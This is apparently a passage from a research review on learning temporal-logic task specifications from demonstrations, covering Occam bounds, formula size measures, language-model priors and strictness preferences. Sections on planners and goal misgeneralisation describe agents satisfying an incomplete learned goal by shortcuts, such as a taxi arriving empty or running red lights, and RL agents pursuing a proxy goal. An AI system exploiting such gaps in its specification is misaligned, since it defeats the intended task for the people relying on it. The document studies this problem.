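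These are worst-case results, for distributions constructed to make the learner fail. In an experiment on data about films and famous people, ten Cate and colleagues compared their own system with ELTL, an existing system with no proven guarantee. With 5 training examples, their system had a median accuracy of 80% and ELTL had 77%. With 75 examples, both reached 98%. Ten Cate and colleagues suspect that ELTL does well because some of its heuristics favour small definitions. The test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the source changes.

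The guarantee also covers the number of examples, not the computing time. In *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC*, Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2025) prove that for the more expressive logic ALC, finding a definition within a given size is NP-complete even with one positive and one negative example. They too find that other classes of learners lack the guarantee. In *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics*, Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2026) examine when the guarantee holds for logics that can also express counting and comparisons between values.

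A learner can prefer strict formulas and still generalise if their size is limited. The most specific definition in the proof can be any length. A learner that picks the strictest formula below a fixed size, as in the method for positive examples that Neider and Roy describe, chooses from a finite class, so the counting bound still applies.

A good learner doesn't have to favour small hypotheses. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse of the 1987 theorem, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthens that converse. If a class of concepts stays the same when lists of exceptions are added to its members, and the class has a PAC learner, then it also has a learner that finds small hypotheses. This allows for other learners that work equally well, and ten Cate and colleagues note that the conditions of the converse don't hold for their problems.

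### What the razor justifies

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 1999 that people conflate two claims under the name "Occam's razor". He accepted that simplicity is desirable in itself, which is reason enough to prefer simpler formulas if the goal is readability, but he rejected the claim that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error is likely to be more accurate on new cases. Sterkenburg quotes his arguments and agrees with many of them, but still defends a version of the razor.

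Domingos relied partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and others in the 1990s. If a trace outside the training set could have any label, then for each world in which the shorter formula labels it correctly, there is another in which the longer one does. So simplicity can't be a better guide than complexity across all these worlds.

Sterkenburg replies that this is true of every learner, including one that prefers long formulas. No method works without assumptions, so it is more useful to ask how well a method does given the assumptions someone already has. The theorems don't conflict with the Occam bound. In most of the worlds they cover, the labels follow no pattern. If coin tosses determined the labels of 369 different traces, the chance that any of 5.1 million formulas would fit them all would be less than one in 10^100. A learner restricted to those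 formulas would almost certainly return nothing, which is unhelpful but not an error.

A harder objection to answer is that the guarantee depends on the class of hypotheses being small, not on the formulas being simple. Judea Pearl wrote in his 1978 analysis that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis", since any other set with the same number of hypotheses would give the same result. Herrmann illustrated this in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that selects from small classes of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. The note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also rejects the idea that such results explain or prove the razor.

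Sterkenburg accepts this as well, and applies the razor to classes of hypotheses instead of single hypotheses. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. A class of 5.1 million formulas can do this for at most 22 traces, because 23 traces have more than 8 million possible labellings. Unlike the length of a formula, the VC dimension doesn't depend on the language used to write the hypotheses. It also doesn't always match ordinary ideas of simplicity. The family of sine curves has only one adjustable number, yet its VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of points of every size that sine curves can label in every possible way.

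His defence starts with someone who has a learning problem and some prior knowledge, and who wants a method that will probably find a nearly best hypothesis among those the knowledge allows. Such a method exists only if this class of hypotheses has finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. This gives the person a reason to express their knowledge as a simple class. Prior knowledge also limits how small the class should be, since a class can be so small that it contains no good hypothesis. Limiting formulas to size 4, for instance, excludes F(p ∧ F g).

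This is a modest reason to favor short formulas. Limiting length is a convenient way to fix a small class in advance, because there are fewer short formulas than long ones. Sterkenburg suggests that this may partly explain why small classes and simple hypotheses so often go together. None of this is a reason to think that the shorter of two formulas in the same class is closer to the truth.

Domingos also objected that the theorems depend on luck. They guarantee good results only if someone picks a small class before seeing the data and "by good fortune" it contains a hypothesis that fits, and they don't specify which class to pick. Sterkenburg gives a good reply in the 2025 paper. With a simple class, the error on the training set is probably close to the true error, so a person who picked a bad class will probably find out and can try another. In practice, a learner that finds no consistent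 formula up to size 4 goes on to size 5.

That reply doesn't help with untested conditions. F g fits every Taxi run perfectly, so nobody can detect the missing pick-up from training error.

Experiments also count against the stronger claim that, as a general rule, the simpler classifier predicts better. Geoffrey Webb wrote software that adds branches to decision trees, and he reports on the page *Occam's Razor in Machine Learning* that the larger trees make fewer prediction errors. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which sets only an upper limit on error, so a hypothesis with a looser limit can still be more accurate.

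The most important objection for robots comes from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, whom Sterkenburg quotes in a footnote. Kelly says the theory deals with passive prediction, while "beliefs are for guiding action and actions can alter the world", including the distribution from which the training data came. Sterkenburg accepts the point but treats it as a limit on the scope of the whole theory, which is fair for passive tasks such as classifying photographs of fish. But a robot that plans to satisfy a learned formula produces the new traces itself. It will look for the easiest way to satisfy the formula, and if the formula omits a condition that takes effort to meet, the easiest way will often be one that no demonstrator took.

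## Does the choice of formula language decide what counts as simple?

The Occam bounds hold for any weights fixed in advance, so they don't determine which formulas should count as short. A formula's length depends on which symbols the language contains and how the learner counts them.

### Two counting rules

Neider and Gavran measure a formula's size by counting its distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts once. Roy and Huang count the nodes in its syntax tree, so a repeated part counts each time it appears. The formula (p U G q) ∨ F G q contains G q twice, and has size 6 by Neider and Gavran's measure and 8 by Roy and Huang's. The formula ¬g U p is larger by Neider and Gavran's measure, because it has four distinct subformulas (g, ¬g, p and the whole formula) but only three nodes, with ¬g counted as one node.

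A difference of one in a formula's size can decide whether the learner keeps a condition. In the example of the robot that should stay out of the dangerous region R, X B ("be in B at the second step"), X ¬R and G ¬R ("never enter R") tied at size 2 under Roy and Huang's rule after the extra negative trace was added. Under Neider and Gavran's rule, ¬R alone has size 2, so X ¬R and G ¬R have size 3, and X B is the only smallest formula. With the same log and the same available formulas, the learner now always returns X B, which allows the robot to enter R at the third step.

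Neider and Gavran's rule generally makes a prohibition one node longer than the matching command, so G ¬r has size 3 and G r has size 2. Roy and Huang's rule gives both the same size. Many safety requirements are prohibitions, so the choice between these rules affects conditions that can be dangerous to omit.

### Counting states

Some learners describe a task with a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) instead of a formula. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time. Its current state and the step it reads determine its next state, and it accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. The usual measure of its size is the number of states.

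The automaton for F g has two states. It starts in the non-accepting state "not there yet", and a step that contains g moves it to the accepting state "arrived", where it stays. The formula G(a → F b), "whenever a occurs, b occurs then or later", has size 5 by either rule, but its automaton also needs only two states. It starts in the accepting state "nothing owed". A step with a but not b moves it to the non-accepting state "b owed", and a step with b moves it back. All other steps leave the state unchanged. One state would not be enough for either task, because a one-state automaton accepts either every trace or none.

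| Formula | Distinct subformulas | Tree nodes, with ¬p as one | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| F g | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X g | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| G ¬r | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| p ∧ X p | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| ¬g U p | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| F(p ∧ F g) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| G(a → F b) | 5 | 5 | 2 |

(The last column includes a state for traces that have already failed, where the automaton needs one.)

Requirements about a particular step, such as p and X g, are short as formulas but need extra states, because the automaton must track which step it has reached. In the first taxi example, the learner preferred X g to F(p ∧ F g), even though X g needs 4 states and F(p ∧ F g) needs only 3.

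It would still not be the smallest automaton for that example. A two-state automaton can test whether a trace has an even number of steps. This test accepts the demonstration {p};{g} and rejects the negative traces {g} and {p}, but no LTL formula expresses it. There are also many two-state automata. Three propositions give eight possible kinds of step, so there are 2^16 × 4 = 262,144 ways to fill in the transitions and accepting states, compared with the 55,800 formulas up to size 6 that Roy and Huang's program generated.

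Other tasks are far simpler as formulas than as automata. A formula that requires ten events in any order, F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀, has size 29 by either rule. A single automaton needs a state for each set of events that may have already happened, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 states.

### What one new symbol can do

Suppose we add the symbol d to the language as an abbreviation for p ∧ F g, which means "the pick-up happens now, and the taxi is at the goal now or later". Then F(p ∧ F g) becomes F d, which has size 2, the same as F g.

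Adding d to the language can change which formula the learner returns. For example, suppose the positive examples are {p};{g} and {};{p};{g}, and the negative examples are {g}, {p} and {g};{p}. Without d, no formula of size 2 or less fits these examples, but X F g, of size 3, does. It requires only that the taxi be at the goal at some step after the first. With d, F d is the only formula of size 2 or less that fits, so the learner returns the whole requirement, including the pick-up.

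F is an abbreviation too, so adding d is no more of a cheat than including F. Neider and Gavran define "eventually" in terms of "until" and then count it as a single operator. In a language without F, one can write F p as ¬p U p, "p happens, and had not happened before then". This has three nodes by Roy and Huang's rule, and no shorter formula is equivalent. But ¬g U p also has three nodes. Without F, "a pick-up happens" is therefore no shorter than "a pick-up happens, with no arrival before it". A learner that prefers the first does so only because "eventually" has its own symbol.

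### The invariance theorem

The theory of description length has a standard answer to this kind of arbitrariness. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a universal programming language U, meaning one that can express any computation. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

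|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V exchanged, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters if x is a million bits long, but even a tiny constant can be decisive for formulas of five symbols. In the four-bit code from the Occam bound, F(p ∧ F g) is 12 bits longer than F g. The definition of d has four symbols, so it takes 16 bits, more than that difference.

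More data does not always help. If two formulas disagree on some of the traces that occur, the evidence grows with the number of traces and eventually outweighs any constant. But no run in the Taxi environment can shift the eight-to-one odds for F g over F(p ∧ F g), or the even odds that result from adding d.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to LTL or finite automata, because neither is universal. As we add events to the ten-event task, the formula grows linearly and the automaton exponentially, so no additive constant can bound the difference between their sizes.

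### Choosing a language to suit the tasks

Since every language favours some tasks, a designer can choose a language in which plausible tasks have short formulas. In practice, specifications tend to repeat a few patterns, and Roy and Huang built their 36 test targets from such patterns. A learner can use only templates based on these patterns, joined by "and", as in Shah and others' 2018 Bayesian model. Typical templates are F x, "x happens"; G ¬x, "x never happens"; and ¬y U x, "x happens, and y does not happen before it".

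An unrestricted learner returns X g in the first taxi example, but these three templates are enough to recover the pick-up requirement. If p and g are the only propositions, no single template fits the three traces, and the only pairs that do are F p ∧ F g and (¬g U p) ∧ F g. Both require a pick-up and an arrival. The restriction rules out X g without any further examples. It would also rule out a task that did concern the second step, and it doesn't recover a condition that the traces don't test.

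Automata allow a similar choice. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) learn a task as several small automata. A trace satisfies the task only if all of them accept it, so each negative example has to be rejected by at least one. For the task with ten events, ten two-state automata can replace the single one with 1,024 states.

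The user decides how many automata to look for, and with more than one there is no longer one obvious measure of size. Suppose a pair with three states each fits the examples, and so does a pair with two and four states. Neither pair is smaller than the other. Lauffer and colleagues therefore return every solution that no other solution beats. One solution beats another if none of its automata is larger than the other's automaton in the same position and at least one is smaller.

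In their first example, an agent has to observe two pairs of events, each pair in a given order. The learner found one small automaton for each order, whereas a single automaton for the same task needs nine states. Searching for several automata is slower than searching for one. With a limit of ten minutes and ten examples, the learner could handle up to 11 automata over two symbols, or 8 over four symbols.

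A second experiment used two demonstrations in a grid world where wind sometimes blows the agent off course. The agent had to reach one kind of tile and avoid another, and if it touched a third kind, it had to touch a fourth before reaching the goal. Lauffer and colleagues combined their learner with demonstration-informed search, which looks for a task that makes the demonstrator's choices unsurprising. They measured size in bits, including bits for each transition that changes the state. If only one event can happen per step, F g has one such transition and G(a → F b) has two, so F g is simpler again. Their three automata captured the task exactly, while the single automaton from an earlier study allowed a sequence of tiles that the task forbids. Both methods took about the same time. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and that task's description is already a list of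 separate requirements, which the new language can express in few bits.

### Using a language model's judgement

A language model can supply a different measure of simplicity, based on how plausible a description sounds. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, tested this on a game in which people see a few numbers from a hidden concept and rate whether other numbers belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that other powers of two belong. One language model proposed concepts in English, and another supplied their prior probabilities. The predictions were reasonably close to the average ratings of eight people, and closer once Ellis tuned the prior to human judgements. When the hypotheses were Python programs instead of English phrases, the fit was much worse, even with a tuned prior. Here too the language of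 the hypotheses made a large difference, but Ellis was measuring agreement with people, and the game has no correct answer.

In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) argue that a designer's explanation is a better guide than Occam's razor when several formulas fit the demonstrations. Their tool, Janaka, gives ChatGPT-4 a set of traces and an English description, then uses a constraint solver to repair the formulas ChatGPT-4 suggests. They judged the results sufficient to express the intended meaning in 16 of 17 cases. Without the descriptions, ChatGPT-4 struggled to produce any useful formula. The success therefore came largely from descriptions that already stated the requirement, and it is not evidence that the model can tell from the traces which task is plausible.

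The grading also looks generous. In one case, whenever a door or window opens, a security system should check for motion until it detects an intruder and eventually sounds an alarm. One formula received 5 out of 5 even though it accepts any trace whose last step has no motion check, whether or not an alarm ever sounds.

*L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) asked the language model Mixtral-8x7B whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable in a grid world much like the one in the automata experiment, and allowed it to answer "unsure". The robot had to reach a recharging tile, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it got wet. The learner combined the answers with two demonstrations and a penalty for larger automata, so the answers supplemented the preference for small hypotheses. Without them, the learner never found an automaton that scored as well as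 the true one. With them, many runs found the true automaton, and others found automata almost indistinguishable from it in that grid world.

In some runs, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues left the drying rule out of the prompt. One of their two search methods still performed almost as well, which they attribute to the demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could have supplied the rule from common sense.

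*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gives length an even smaller role, since its penalty for program length is optional. A model that handles both images and text proposes short Python programs, which translate into goals, sequences of goals and constraints in a small part of LTL. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstrations would be if each program were the true task. In tests in a two-dimensional simulation and on a real robot arm, the method's success rate in new scenes was higher than that of planning methods based on the same kind of model, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. Zandonati and colleagues credit the gain to the planner's scores. Since the methods they compared with also used such a model, the result doesn't show that the model's sense of plausibility works better than a preference for short programs.

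Critics can object that all this only moves the assumption from a list of operators into a model's training data. That is true, but some assumption is unavoidable, and this one may be better informed. A language model has read that taxis carry passengers and should stop at red lights, which a count of symbols cannot reflect. Its probabilities for complete formulas also add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights in the Occam bound if someone fixes them before seeing the traces. (Janaka and Rational Inverse Reasoning don't meet this condition, because their models see the demonstrations before proposing anything.)

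Using a language model's prior makes the assumption harder to inspect. An engineer can read a list of three templates and notice that one is missing, but nobody can read a language model's prior that way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call the model's common sense a "double-edged sword" when the rules are nuanced or counter-intuitive, and they expect demonstrations to correct its mistakes. But demonstrations can't correct a wrong guess about a condition they don't test, because they fit that guess as well as the right one.

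## When does a short formula work in a new environment, and when does it fail?

Suppose a learner omits a condition c from its formula because its training environment never allowed c to be violated. Whether the formula works in a new environment depends on two facts that the training traces do not contain, namely whether anyone wanted c and whether the new environment also enforces it.

| | The new environment also enforces c | The new environment allows violations of c |
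|---|---|---|
| c was an accident of training | leaving c out makes no difference | leaving c out helps |
| c was part of the task | leaving c out does no harm | leaving c out can cause a silent failure |

The taxi can illustrate all four cases. For the top row, suppose every route to the goal in the training town crosses a bridge, and let b mean that the taxi is on a bridge. Every successful run then satisfies F(b ∧ F g), "cross a bridge and reach the goal then or later", although crossing a bridge isn't part of the intended task. In a second town where a river also separates the taxi from the goal, F g and F(b ∧ F g) accept the same runs. In a town without a river, no run makes b true, so a taxi that had to satisfy the longer formula could never finish its task, while a taxi given F g would drive to the goal.

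In the bottom row, F g omits the pick-up condition. If an arrival counts in the second town only when a passenger is on board, as in the training environment, F g still implies a pick-up. But if only the taxi's position counts, an empty taxi at the right address satisfies F g.

The two rows look identical in training because every successful run both crosses a bridge and carries a passenger. A learner that prefers short formulas drops both conditions, but it should drop only the bridge condition. A learner that kept every condition its training environment enforced would wrongly keep the bridge condition too.

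The table covers only conditions that the learner leaves out. A short formula can also require something that happened in the demonstrations only by accident. The formula p from the earlier example requires a pick-up at the first step, so no run satisfies it in a town where the passenger waits around the corner. This failure is easy to notice, because a program that searches for a run satisfying the formula finds none. If the formula instead omits a requirement, the program still finds a run that satisfies the formula, so the failure is harder to notice.

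### A planner looks for the cheapest run

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions whose trace satisfies a given formula, usually the shortest such sequence. In an invented example, a taxi in a new town can reach the goal empty in 4 steps, or fetch the passenger first and arrive in 9, and the trace records only the taxi's position.

A planner that receives F g and minimises steps will drive to the goal empty every time, because picking up the passenger takes five more steps and the formula doesn't require it. F g made no errors on the training traces, and these new runs all satisfy it, but every one of them violates the intended task. Given F(p ∧ F g), the same planner takes 9 steps and delivers the passenger.

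The change of town is only part of the explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers in the new town bring a passenger to the goal on 99 of every 100 trips and arrive empty on the other one. F g then misclassifies only 1% of their trips. The Occam bound limits this kind of error as long as the traces keep coming from the same source. But the planner's runs come from a different source, because it searches all the runs that F g accepts and returns the optimal one. In this example the optimal run arrives empty, so 100% of the planner's trips arrive empty, compared with 1% of the drivers'.

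More generally, let φ be the learned formula, m the lowest cost of a run that satisfies φ but violates c, and n the lowest cost of a run that satisfies both. The planner violates c if m < n and satisfies it if n < m. If m = n, the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties. A new environment that allows violations therefore causes a failure only if violating c costs no more than satisfying it. If the town charged empty taxis a toll worth six steps, the empty trip would cost 10, and the planner would fetch the passenger even though F g doesn't require it.

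Without such a penalty, the planner is likely to violate any condition that takes effort to meet. If boarding takes one step, the taxi can save that step by driving the same route without stopping, so the planner would leave behind even a passenger standing on that route. It would also run red lights, because obeying them means waiting. A better planner is more likely to break these rules because it finds such shortcuts more reliably.

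Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a related definition for agents that learn by trial and error. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal that leads to much the same behaviour in most training situations. A level (one particular layout of a game) is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The town with the toll is non-distinguishing by this definition, although F g and F(p ∧ F g) disagree about some trips a taxi could make there. Roy and Huang's equivalence relative to an environment is stricter, because it also covers expensive traces that no planner would choose. An agent's perfect behaviour in a level that permits violations therefore doesn't show that its formula is complete.

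### Corrupted traces

Sensor errors are another accidental feature of the training data. A formula usually needs extra symbols to reproduce one, which suggests that a preference for short formulas should help when the recordings are unreliable. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, by Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, deals with both errors in the traces and wrong labels.

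For each recorded trace, their learner considers every trace that differs from it in at most k entries, where an entry is the truth value of one proposition at one step. For example, if the propositions are a and b and k = 1, the trace {a};{b} gives a group of five candidates, including the recorded trace. The learner then looks for the smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one candidate from each group, except for a permitted share of the groups.

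In their main test, Fahim and colleagues used a cooling system whose intended rule is G((hot ∧ occ) → X ac), meaning "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". They generated positive and negative traces from this rule, corrupted one proposition over a few steps, and allowed up to 25% misclassification. They compared their learner with Flie, an existing tool that tolerates wrong labels but assumes the traces are accurate. They also tested a modified Flie that lets the user require the formula to mention certain propositions, in this case ac and occ.

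Three learners, each tested on four kinds of corruption, produced twelve formulas, and none was the intended rule. Flie returned formulas such as X hot, "the room is hot at the second step". The new learner returned G(ac → occ), "the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied", in three of the four cases, and the modified Flie returned it once. Fahim and colleagues consider this formula closer to the truth, though they acknowledge that it reverses the direction of the rule and drops the temperature and the time step. No formula from the new learner or the modified Flie contained hot, the only proposition the user had not insisted on.

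How close G(ac → occ) is to the intended rule depends on its use. It describes a working system reasonably well, but it is useless as an instruction to a planner, because the easiest way to satisfy it is never to turn the air conditioning on. That would break the intended rule whenever the room was hot and occupied.

In six further tests on common patterns, no learner recovered the original formula exactly, although by the authors' count the new learner recovered part of the temporal structure in five. It sometimes lost a requirement and sometimes an alternative:

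| Original formula | Formula from the new learner | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ | permits x₀ after the first step |
| F x₀ | x₀ | requires x₀ at the first step |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | ¬x₀ U x₁ | rejects runs in which x₁ never happens |

These experiments provide little evidence that shortness helps. All three learners look for the smallest formula, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of modelling the errors. Some of the improvement over Flie came from the user's list of required propositions, since Flie produced better formulas for the cooling system when given that list. The environment stayed the same throughout, and Fahim and colleagues judged closeness by inspecting the formulas. They call the results preliminary.

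### Explaining a robot's failures

Ghiorzi and colleagues' robotics study shows the benefits and drawbacks of a short formula more clearly. The humanoid robot R1 has to take an item from a person and carry it to a destination before its battery runs out, and it can recharge on the way. Twelve propositions record the robot's position, its battery level and whether it is holding the item. The learner gets successful runs as positive examples and failed runs as negative ones.

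In the first simulation, the shortest formula had five symbols and meant, roughly, that the robot eventually reaches the destination area. Ghiorzi and colleagues found this "slightly disappointing" because it ignores the battery. They then disabled the two position propositions in that formula and ran the search again. The new formula had nine symbols and required the robot to have at least 25% charge just after entering the kitchen area, which was enough to reach the destination.

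The first formula explains the failures poorly, since an engineer already knows that the failed runs didn't arrive, but it might be the better task for a planner. The 25% battery threshold reflects the distance from one kitchen entrance to one destination. A larger building might require 40%, and a small one 10%. A planner that can predict battery use will recharge when it needs to in order to reach the destination. The battery condition belongs in the top row of the table, because it helped to explain the failures in one building but nobody wants it for its own sake.

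In their second set of experiments, Ghiorzi and colleagues blocked one passage at a time in a simulated museum. When they blocked the way to the person, the learner returned "the robot eventually grasps the item", which points to the cause. When they blocked the kitchen, it returned a formula meaning that the robot eventually enters the kitchen area and stays there. It returned the same formula when they blocked the charging station, even though the cause was different. The learner found a formula about the charging station only after they disabled the proposition that made the shorter explanation possible.

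Ghiorzi and colleagues report that they replicated their simulation results on the real robot. When a real person refused to hand over the item, the learner again returned "the robot eventually grasps the item". Finding the same short formula in simulation and on the robot is mildly encouraging, but the learner received fresh traces each time, so this is a weaker test than learning a formula in one building and using it in another.

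### Moving a learned formula to a changed environment

Researchers often cite robustness to change as a reason to learn formulas or automata. For example, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) describes them as "semantically robust to changes in the workspace". Few experiments seem to test this by moving a learned formula to a changed environment.

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) describe a robot in a grid that has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. They first used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward that would account for a demonstrator's behaviour. In the original grid, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile and left the reward unchanged, the path with the highest total reward went through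 the lava.

The reward failed because it is a sum, so an early gain can outweigh a penalty. The agent discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.69 per step, so a reward five steps further away was worth only about 16% as much. Under a formula such as G ¬lava ∧ F recharge, no gain can make up for entering lava, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that an agent that satisfies it must avoid lava in the changed grid too.

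That is true, but it follows from the meaning of the formula, and they report no measurements in the changed grid. They also programmed the lava condition in advance, so the robot did not learn it. The rule it learned, from five demonstrations and 930 candidate formulas, was that after getting wet it must dry off before recharging. The learner found this rule exactly, but it did so by comparing how often the demonstrators satisfied each candidate with how often random actions would, rather than by preferring short formulas.

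In a grid without water, the robot would never get wet, so the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations would omit the rule that it must dry off before recharging. If someone later added water between the robot and the recharging tile, the robot could recharge while wet without violating that formula.

Other studies test new environments, but with formulas that people wrote. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, call a demonstration an inherently incomplete specification, given for one starting situation, and warn that a robot may behave unsafely in another. The user writes the requirements, and the program uses them to rank the demonstrations and infer a reward. The robot can then train with that reward on an unseen map of the same size, where it also checks its partial runs against the user's strict requirements.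 Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also let an expert add safety requirements that the demonstrations lacked, and train the system to satisfy them on new inputs. Neither study tests whether a learner would have found those requirements by itself.

*Transfer* can also mean reusing skills from earlier tasks to satisfy new formulas, as in *LTL-Transfer* (2022), where the formula changes rather than the environment. The best evidence that short formulas work in new environments is probably Zandonati and colleagues' success in new scenes, but they didn't compare short programs with longer ones that fitted the demonstrations equally well.

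A direct test would not be hard to build. One could learn formulas from runs in Taxi and DoorKey, then give them to a planner in modified copies where an empty taxi can register an arrival or the door has no lock. For any single formula, the outcome follows from the costs of the available runs. But nobody can work out in advance how often omitted conditions matter in realistic tasks and how often they are accidents like the bridge.

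### Trained policies with a simpler goal than intended

Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way without any explicit formula. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later varied this share in three maze games. To avoid the problem, standard training needed levels where the true goal and the proxy led to different behaviour. These had to make up about 10% of levels in two of the games and 1% in the third. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls far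 short of the best possible score usually needed fewer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, using over 100 training sequences, and tested them in 276 new environments. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. The easiest goal for a network to learn therefore depends on which features it picks up most readily and on its earlier training, and a count of symbols would not predict it.

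## Can a preference for strict formulas bring missing conditions back?

Every successful run in the Taxi environment includes a pick-up, but the smallest-formula rule ignores this. If the task were only to reach the goal, it would be surprising for a passenger to be on board every time. Some learners treat such a regularity as evidence about the task. They prefer strict formulas, which accept few traces, and balance this preference against the usual one for short formulas.

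### The size principle

Much of this work relies on the size principle, described by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Suppose examples are drawn at random from all the observations that a hypothesis allows. If it allows N observations, each has a probability of 1/N, and n independent examples together have a probability of (1/N)^n. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, one that allows fewer observations therefore becomes more probable relative to the others with each new example.

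In the number game that Ellis used, the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers but only seven powers of two, so these four examples are (50/7)^4, or about 2,600, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". The examples therefore favor "powers of two" even if no one tells the learner that 10 or 38 doesn't belong.

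The principle is attractive for learning tasks because it needs no negative examples. But it assumes that the demonstrator chooses at random among all the traces the task allows. A taxi driver doesn't choose routes at random, and the streets rule out many of those traces.

### Choosing clauses from a template

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, applied the size principle to LTL in 2018. A longer version, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, added negative examples and more experiments. Their learner considers only formulas that join three kinds of clause with "and":

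| Kind of clause | Formula | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| always | G τ | the person's wrists stay away from the centrepiece |
| eventually | π → F ω | if there is dessert, the dessert spoon goes on the table |
| in order | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | the small plate doesn't go down before the large one |

Here π is a condition that holds or fails from the start, such as whether the menu includes dessert. The user supplies the propositions and the lists of possible subtasks and constraints, and the learner decides which clauses to include. Since "and" joins the clauses, an extra clause can only make the formula stricter or leave its meaning unchanged. A preference for strict formulas therefore favors adding clauses, which conflicts with a preference for short ones.

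Shah and colleagues compared two likelihoods, which are rules for how probable a demonstration is under a given formula. The first assigns a probability of 1 − ε to a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε to one that doesn't, so all formulas that fit the demonstration get the same likelihood. The second gives stricter formulas a higher likelihood when the demonstration satisfies them. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the formula true. If all combinations are equally likely, a random trace satisfies the formula with probability 1/2^N. By the size principle, a demonstration that satisfies the formula has a likelihood proportional to 2^N, so adding a clause that the demonstration also satisfies doubles the likelihood.

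This doubling soon outweighs a moderate preference for short formulas. For example, under the prior that halves with each node, F g starts out eight times as probable as F p ∧ F g ("a pick-up and an arrival both happen"). After three demonstrations that contain both events, the two formulas are equally probable, and after a fourth, the longer one is twice as probable.

Counting clauses is only a rough measure of strictness. Of all possible three-step traces, 7/8 satisfy F p and only 1/8 satisfy G ¬r, yet each clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration. The learner also counts redundant clauses. If a robot must visit four points in a fixed order, the template lists all six pairs, although the three pairs of neighbours imply the rest. The six clauses multiply the likelihood of each demonstration by 64, whereas the three would multiply it by 8.

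### What the prior already favoured

Shah and colleagues found that, with the likelihood that ignores strictness, the learner gave more weight to formulas that had a high prior probability and fitted all the demonstrations, which they describe as mostly "simple, non-informative formulas". The other likelihood favoured more complex formulas that explained the demonstrations correctly. Strictness therefore appears to have directly outweighed shortness.

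The prior makes this reading doubtful. It includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with a probability of 0.8, so before any demonstration, the full list of these clauses is more probable than any other selection. For these two kinds of clause, the prior is closer to the opposite of a simplicity prior.

The result still makes sense when all the selections are considered together. The comparison used a task with four points to visit and five threats to avoid. Its prior always puts the four points in a single order, which leaves nine clauses to include or omit. Suppose all nine belong to the task and every demonstration satisfies them. Under the first likelihood, the demonstrations do not change the prior, so the complete set keeps a probability of 0.8^9, or 13%, and the other 511 selections share the rest. Under the second likelihood, five demonstrations raise the odds for each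 clause from 4:1 to 128:1, and the probability of the complete set rises to 93%.

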